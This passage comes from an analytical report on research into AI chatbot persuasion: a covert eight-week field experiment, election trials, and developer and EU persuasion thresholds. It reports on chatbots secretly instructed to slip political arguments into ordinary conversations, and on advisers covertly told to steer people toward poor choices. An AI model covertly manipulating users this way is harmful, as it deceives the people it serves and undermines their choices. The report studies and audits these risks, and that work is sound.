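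The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income, which is one reason for the weak result. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had seen any mention of it. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. This raised the share to 60% by the end, but the chatbot had mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

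Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on those who received the message. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instructions influenced only those people, the average effect on them was

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations.

If exposed people had moved as far as people in the open conversation, the whole group would have moved by 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18, which is five times the observed amount. Rarity therefore explains only part of the gap. The remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that mentioned basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

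Hearing more of these remarks didn't seem to change people's opinions more. Participants in the top third, ranked by how many openings their earlier conversations had suggested, heard more than twice as many arguments as those in the bottom third, but their opinions changed no more. The effect was larger, at 0.099, among people who had raised a relevant subject within a day of the final survey. This is consistent with people soon forgetting a brief remark, though these participants selected themselves by what they chose to discuss.

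### Whether surveys overstate the danger

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation. They add that a company that tried harder to persuade would put users off, since even the restrained version made users rate the service as slightly more biased and say they were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

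The conclusion is convincing for the case tested, in which a company changes a general chatbot's instructions and wants to remain unnoticed. The commercial deterrent looks weaker. Willingness to keep using the service fell by only 0.14 on a five-point scale, and the stealth group trusted the chatbot as much as the others did and sent about as many messages. A company might accept that drop if it cared enough about the outcome.

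The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show whether the effect of slow, repeated persuasion lasts longer than that of a single conversation.

### Experiments with voters before elections

In 2024 and 2025, Hause Lin led a team, including Rand, that tested chatbots on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Simon explains that the researchers randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the conversations changed people's preferences between candidates several times as much as political advertisements typically do.

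PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports that the Canadian and Polish experiments gave similar results to the American one. The chatbots were less than half as persuasive when the researchers stopped them from using facts and evidence. The team also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and support rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics who talked with a chatbot that favoured the measure. Voters are probably easier to persuade on an obscure ballot question than in a presidential race.

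These experiments are more realistic than most because the elections were real and people already had opinions about the candidates. But the participants had agreed to take part and talked with the chatbot they were given. The results are good evidence that a conversation with a chatbot can influence voters close to an election, but they don't show how many voters would start one.

Chatbots' advantage over advertising is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements in a single experiment on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and found them about equally persuasive. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, so a newer model might have done better.

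### How many people will talk politics with a chatbot

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Simon and Tadepalli think that AI persuasion mostly fails at the first step, because people in ordinary life have little reason to sit through a long political argument with an AI.

Campaigns that sent AI-written text messages to voters in 2026 give some idea of how many people reply. In Wisconsin, the organisation Defend Our Courts texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 responded, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. That is about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites another campaign in which 1.7% of voters replied.

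A partner at Vector Political, which sells this kind of texting, gave higher figures in OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026). He said 5% to 10% of people respond, and 10% to 20% of those exchange ten or more texts. But he also said the company had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages. Both statements could be true if each voter received several messages.

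If 10% to 20% of those who replied in Wisconsin had long exchanges, that would be 1,000 to 2,000 people. If each exchange had the full 21-point effect of the open conversation about basic income, the campaign would have gained roughly 200 to 400 votes from 1.1 million texts. Even this estimate is probably too high, because opinions about candidates are harder to change and the effect would have to last until people voted.

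Few people bring up elections with chatbots on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that elections or voting came up in 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics and social issues more broadly accounted for 5.75%. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) describes a May survey in which 15% of respondents said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles. Half a percent of a popular chatbot's conversations is still a large number, so its owner has far more opportunities to persuade voters than a campaign that texts strangers.

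People's dislike of AI outreach may not reduce its reach much further. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in each of Britain and the United States about campaign outreach that was either informative or persuasive and came from either a person or an AI. People considered AI outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom, and trusted the organisation behind it less. However, describing the campaigner as an AI didn't clearly reduce their stated willingness to take part.

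Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because most of the money went on advertisements rather than conversations and many other things influence an election. Low reply rates support his argument better, although they don't make chatbots useless to campaigns. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, and $100 with traditional methods, but that traditional methods are much easier to expand.

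### Companionship, fraud and advice

Velez and colleagues tested one political issue for eight weeks, and their result may not apply when the user raises the subject and wants an answer, as when someone asks a chatbot which medicine to buy. In the book-shopping experiment by Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, shoppers came to the chatbot for a recommendation, and the share who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade them.

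In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people scenarios such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a fight with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three poor ones. Some participants consulted a neutral AI adviser, and others consulted one secretly instructed to promote a poor option.

The secret instructions increased the share of people who preferred a poor option by as much as 38 percentage points for financial decisions and 20 points for emotional ones, according to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Between 76% and 87% of participants still described the dishonest advisers as helpful. These were scenarios in a study, and people might be more careful with their own money or friendships. But the results suggest that concealing an aim weakens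 persuasion much less when the aim concerns the question the user asked.

Fraud also differs from politics in that a campaign needs to influence thousands of people to change a result, while a fraudster can make a living from a handful. A 1% reply rate that would be too low for a campaign might be more than enough for a fraudster. With companion chatbots, people may talk for months about their feelings and relationships, which gives the chatbot far more openings to persuade them than the topic of basic income did. Neither field experiment tested fraud, companion chatbots or the workplace, where an employee may have to use an assistant that somebody else controls.

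Stronger models might also find opportunities to persuade that the tested ones missed. Most participants in the eight-week experiment used the default model, DeepSeek V3.2, and only 28% ever used the more capable Claude Sonnet 5. In a separate trial with open conversations, Claude moved opinions by 0.82 standard deviations and DeepSeek by 0.56. The researchers also used only written instructions, whereas a determined company could use persuasion post-training.

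### What a small field effect means for both worries

A small effect in ordinary use lowers both the estimate of the risk and the value of published techniques. Most persuasion research shows how to be more convincing once someone is listening, so a propagandist whose messages go unanswered gains almost nothing from it. The UK institute's instruction to use facts added 2.29 points to the persuasive effect in conversations with volunteers. If it had the same effect on the 1% of voters who answer a text, it would move the average voter by only about 0.02 points.

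The best-known technique, listing one fact after another, is also difficult to use in secret. It takes space, and a chatbot that lists facts about basic income when someone has asked for help with a budget will attract attention. Velez and colleagues used the openly persuasive instructions to write alternative replies to 437 real messages, then scored these and the stealth replies with a model trained to predict which replies people prefer. The stealth reply scored higher 67% of the time.

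Velez and colleagues did publish details about the harder step, including the full secret instructions, the method used to refine them, and the changes to the home page and news summary that nearly doubled exposure. Most of this is useful only to someone who runs a chatbot service, and a large company could discover it from its own records. A smaller operator with a few thousand loyal users would learn more from the paper.

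The paper also supports a defence against covert persuasion, which has to appear in what a chatbot writes. Auditors could send the same questions repeatedly and check whether the replies become more political, without having to persuade anyone. This test would work less well for advice and fraud, where a biased recommendation can look like an ordinary answer and only the target may see it. People in those settings are already paying attention, so the risk remains and published techniques are still useful to manipulators.

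## How developers and regulators have used persuasion measurements

An outside auditor can find that a chatbot is too persuasive, but only its developer can change it for every user, and only a government can force the developer to do so. Several AI companies have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to hold back any model that crosses a set threshold. OpenAI's list of these abilities included persuasion from December 2023 until April 2025. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its list in September 2025.

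### OpenAI's persuasion thresholds

OpenAI (2023) set out its policy on catastrophic risks in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It promised to track four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting on their own, and persuasion. OpenAI would give each model one of four grades for each risk. The table shows the grades for persuasion and what OpenAI could do with a model that still had each grade after OpenAI added safeguards.

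| Grade | How persuasive the model is | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Like a low-quality article | Release it |
| Medium | Like typical human writing, or a conversation with a typical person | Release it |
| High | Like a "country-wide change agent" | Develop it further, but not release it |
| Critical | Able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | Neither release it nor develop it further |

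OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion usually takes a lot of human effort, and that a model could produce it at almost no cost. It called its thresholds speculative. It also promised to test models in their most dangerous known form, including versions fine-tuned for misuse.

One of OpenAI's tests used archived debates from r/changemyview, the forum in the Zurich experiment, and gave GPT-4o the 78th-percentile score that Linch cited.

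A score like this can show that a model has reached Medium, which only requires matching typical human writing, but not that it has reached High, because a model could be more persuasive than every user of a Reddit forum and still be unable to sway a country. Better experiments have the same problem. In the 2026 British trials, AI models moved opinions almost three times as far as lay people did, well above the standard for Medium. But OpenAI never specified how far a country-wide change agent moves opinions, so the trials couldn't show whether those models had reached High.

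### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the policy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for advanced AI to cause severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can closely track the ability that would cause it.
- **Severe:** it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
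- **Net new:** people could not have caused the same harm, on that scale or at that cost, with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly put it right.

OpenAI also created a list of "research categories" for risks that don't yet meet the criteria but that it wants to study. Persuasion is on neither list. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company as saying that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and that many of them "require solutions at a systemic or societal level".

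The passage doesn't specify which criteria persuasion fails. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, could find only one that it might fail, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion may also fall outside the definition of severe harm, since a propagandist could swing an election without killing anyone or causing much economic damage.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) listed what the company would rely on instead: the Model Spec, its public rules for how its models should behave; restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. It also mentioned the company's work on C2PA, an industry standard for recording where digital content came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject.

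Most of these measures concern what customers do with a model after its release. They can stop a campaign from breaking the rules, but they don't show whether a new model is more persuasive than the old one. A month earlier, OpenAI had released a version of GPT-4o that UK researchers later found to be less accurate and 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor. The old policy probably wouldn't have stopped that release, since both versions could have been graded Medium. But testing under that policy might have revealed the change before millions of people used the model.

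### The arguments over OpenAI's decision

Mowshowitz objected that successful persuasion can be hard to reverse because the people persuaded no longer want to reverse it. An extremely persuasive model might convince people that it wasn't persuasive. He accepted that OpenAI could deal with weaker persuasion in other ways. But he thought society could not respond adequately to a model at the old Critical level, so the company should look for signs of one well in advance.

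The evidence on current models is more reassuring. Most of the effect of a single conversation fades within months, and an immediate correction reversed the beliefs that GPT-4o had created about conspiracy theories. However, Mowshowitz is worried about much stronger models that people might consult every day, which these results don't cover.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, an article for *Fortune* magazine. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or might cover it in its existing rules on model development and use. He said it remained to be seen how this would work in politics. Courtney Radsch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution, argued that OpenAI had ignored the danger to particular groups, such as children and people living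 under authoritarian governments.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked not to be named, defended the decision. He thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He added that persuasion is hard to test before release and is a more ambiguous danger than a chemical attack.

The same persuasive skill can help a doctor or a fraudster. A company can measure how much a model changes people's opinions before releasing it, as Google has done, but it is much harder to work out how many points of opinion change would amount to a catastrophe.

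Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised a different change, the removal of the requirement to test fine-tuned models. This also matters for persuasion because the UK institute's experiments showed that developers can make a model more persuasive after its main training, and a test of the standard version alone could miss the increase.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

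Google DeepMind (2025) announced its threshold for "harmful manipulation" that September. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, enough that severe harm would reasonably be expected. Before releasing such a model, Google would have to review its safeguards and prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It would also be expected to protect the model's weights against theft.

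Google calls the threshold exploratory. It has no lower threshold for manipulation, as it does for some other dangers, to catch significant harm before it becomes severe. It recommends only moderate security for the model weights, because manipulation tends to do its damage slowly and society can defend itself. This seems close to OpenAI's reasoning about harms that are neither instantaneous nor irremediable, but Google lowered the precautions, while OpenAI removed the category.

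The first major test was of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google had set an alert threshold below its main threshold to warn when a model was approaching the main one. It reported that the model's results "did not near" the alert threshold and judged the model acceptable for release. The published results came only from participants in Britain. Google measured their behaviour by whether they would sign a petition or donate to a cause.

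The larger studies that Akbulut and colleagues published four months later suggest that this was too narrow. In their finance trials, people divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum in local currency, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their plan. Both versions of the model persuaded more people than the information cards did to reverse their preference and to stake the bonus. In the health trials, neither version was better than the cards at getting people to give up money.

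Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Akbulut and colleagues warn that results from one region may not apply in another. A company that sells a chatbot worldwide can't show that it is safe just by testing whether it changes British people's opinions about public policy.

### European rules on manipulation

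Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's voluntary 2025 code of practice for developers of general-purpose models also covers harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, both define manipulation mainly by the harm it does.

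No trial can directly show that a model does what Article 5 of the EU AI Act forbids, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues instead used minor harms, such as a poor choice between two fictitious supplements, as a warning sign. They also point out that small harms to individuals could add up to a large harm to society, which a rule about significant harm might miss. Most of the political conversations in the British experiments would probably be legal, since arguing openly for a policy isn't subliminal.

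Compliance with the Act's disclosure rule, Article 50, is much easier to check, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labelling a chatbot as an AI did not measurably change its influence.

In April 2025, Goldman and Kahn reported that some members of the European Parliament were unhappy that a draft of the code no longer required companies to test for disinformation and threats to democracy, only to consider doing so. The final code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published policies, but only in a limited way.

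OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the European code and a Californian law. The document lists harmful manipulation, such as influence operations and election interference, as one of four systemic risks. It describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks (cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control) but none for manipulation. OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation, and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

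OpenAI's preference for monitoring is reasonable for influence operations, because a company can spot hundreds of accounts working together only once they are active, and no test of the model would reveal them. But monitoring the accounts doesn't measure how much each conversation changes the listener's mind.

### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, includes persuasion in its regular reports on the risks of advanced AI. Its researchers earlier tested models' persuasiveness on people, using nine controversial topics, and found that more capable models were generally more persuasive. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead tested how well models persuaded other language models.

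Researchers tested ten recent models on how well they could reverse another model's opinion and manipulate its vote. Gemini 3 Pro had success rates of 98.8% on opinions and 92.7% on votes. ByteDance's Doubao had the lowest success rate on opinions (82.2%) and the highest on votes (94.4%). The opinion task counted any shift in the intended direction as a success, which made high scores easy to get.

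GPT-5.2 came last on votes and had the smallest average effect on opinions. These results may reflect a tendency to refuse rather than a lack of ability, since the same model mostly refused to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues built a defence against persuasion as well as testing for it, which most groups that run such tests have not done. They trained two Qwen models on 9,566 records of human behaviour, with added reasoning about how people resist persuasion, then used reinforcement learning to reward the models for holding their positions. The average opinion shift fell from 3.56 points to 1.34 in the smaller model and from 3.29 to 1.68 in the larger one.

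This protects models rather than people. It could be useful as AI assistants begin to shop and negotiate for their users, since a seller's chatbot might try to talk a buyer's assistant into a bad deal. Liu and colleagues report no loss of general ability, but their benchmarks, in subjects such as coding and science, wouldn't show whether the trained models had also become resistant to good arguments.

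### The Yale comparison of commercial models

Political scientists and statisticians at Yale University directly compared the leading companies' chatbots in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which reports two experiments with 19,145 participants in total. The chatbots argued about raising the US minimum wage to $15 an hour and about letting illegal immigrants pay the lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. The main outcome was the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, compared with a control group that mostly watched a non-political video.

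In August 2025, the researchers compared four chatbots with campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. On immigration, the chatbots raised the share by an average of 20.3 percentage points and the advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 and 5.9. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because the advertisement failed to play, so the researchers used results from their earlier study and adjusted them for differences between the participants.

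In November, they tested newer models from three of the companies and retested Grok 4. Each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Half received a basic instruction to persuade, and the other half received the UK institute's instruction to use facts.

| Model | Overall effect (percentage points) | With the basic instruction | With the instruction to use facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
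| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The overall ranking is uncertain because effects varied so much between issues and sides that the 95% intervals for Claude (about 9 to 29 points) and Grok (6 to 18) overlap. The minimum wage results are stronger evidence that Claude was more persuasive than Grok. On that issue, Claude moved 16.7% of people and Grok 10.7%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier Claude model had also come first on both issues in August.

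The ranking also depends on the instruction. GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the basic instruction and the least persuasive when told to use facts. GPT-4.1 had shown the same pattern in August, falling from 17.1 points to 12.7, so this is probably a real feature of OpenAI's models. Copying the UK institute's best instruction into one of them would have made it less persuasive. Published techniques may become outdated as models change, and persuaders would need to run new tests to know whether they still work.

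To find out what GPT-5 was doing differently, Chen and colleagues had another model rate 4,790 conversations for their use of ten strategies. With the basic instruction, GPT-5 was unusually likely to urge people to act, for example by signing a petition. People changed their minds more in conversations with more of these appeals, but not measurably more in conversations with more sources and statistics. This is a correlation, and GPT-5 may have suggested a petition mainly to people who were already starting to agree.

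A regulator could use a comparison like this to see which companies' models are becoming more persuasive, but it is not a safety ranking. Although Grok 4 was the least persuasive model tested at Yale, it readily used false claims to promote conspiracy theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues. A persuasion score needs to appear beside scores for the model's willingness to persuade and the accuracy of its claims.

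### Decisions that followed from the results

None of these companies attributes a delayed release, a new safeguard or a new rule to a measured persuasive effect in its documents. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro and released it. OpenAI didn't cite any test result when it dropped persuasion. The companies may have changed models privately after poor results, but outsiders have no way to know whether the tests led to such changes.

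At Google, the policy seems to have led to the measurements. The published studies came after the company introduced its manipulation threshold. When it introduced the threshold, a representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests to track the ability (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google changed Gemini 2.5 Pro after hearing from Kowal and colleagues, which is the closest example of a safeguard that can be traced to a study. But the study tested whether the model was willing to persuade, not how persuasive it was, and the improvement didn't last. The UK institute refused to share its transcripts because of a persuasion result. That decision restricts researchers and has no effect on chatbots.

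A model can become noticeably more persuasive with every release without triggering a response, partly because companies have set their thresholds at the level of catastrophe, while experiments find shifts of opinion that mostly fade. A developer could instead agree to investigate whenever a new version is, for example, three points more persuasive than the last on a 0 to 100 scale, a rule that would have required an investigation of the GPT-4o update.

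Such a test would be affordable. If people's final ratings typically vary by 20 points after allowing for their starting opinions, the number of people needed to talk with each version is about

2 × (2.8 × 20 / 3)² ≈ 700.

A test has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three points, at the usual standard of significance, if that difference is 2.8 times its standard error. Google's test of Gemini 3 Pro had 421 people in its chatbot condition, which was probably too few to meet that standard. Google later recruited more than 10,000 people for its research, so it was able to run a larger test.

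### Testing in private and publishing a summary

Companies could also reduce the risk of spreading persuasion techniques by testing their models privately and publishing only the conclusions. Google came close to this with Gemini 3 Pro. It published an outline of the method, the number of participants and a chart of the results. A propagandist could learn almost nothing from these, but Google had everything it needed to decide whether to release the model. It could also test unreleased versions and fix problems before release.

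However, people outside Google have to take the conclusion on trust. Google didn't publish the value of its alert threshold, so readers can't tell how far below it the model was, or whether the threshold was sensible. They also can't check whether Google's instructions brought out the model's full ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 review by a member of the research organisation GovAI, criticises the company for relying on its own judgement and for not explaining who can block a release. The reviewer notes that Anthropic has promised to seek outside review of its risk reports under certain conditions.

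A company can also easily end a private testing programme. After OpenAI dropped persuasion from its testing, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told *Fortune* that it would be troubling if companies downgraded risks just as their models were approaching them. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 that same week without a safety report, saying it wasn't one of its most advanced models.

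*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) later announced that Google was releasing all the materials needed to run the same studies with human participants. Other researchers can now repeat the test on Gemini or a rival model. The materials presumably include the instructions for manipulating people, but these seem of little use to an attacker because they rely on familiar tactics, which didn't make the model more persuasive on public policy.

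Outsiders still can't repeat the test before a model is released, when the result would matter most. An independent laboratory could repeat it under a confidentiality agreement. The outside specialists who tested an early version of Gemini 3 Pro didn't measure changes in people's opinions. Regulators could also ask for details in confidence. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the public summary of the safety framework it prepared under the European code.

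Companies have a good reason not to publish transcripts or models trained to persuade. But they could publish the threshold, the average effect and its margin of error, the size of the study and what the control group did, since none of that would help anyone write a more persuasive message. Outsiders need all of it to judge whether a company was right to release its model.
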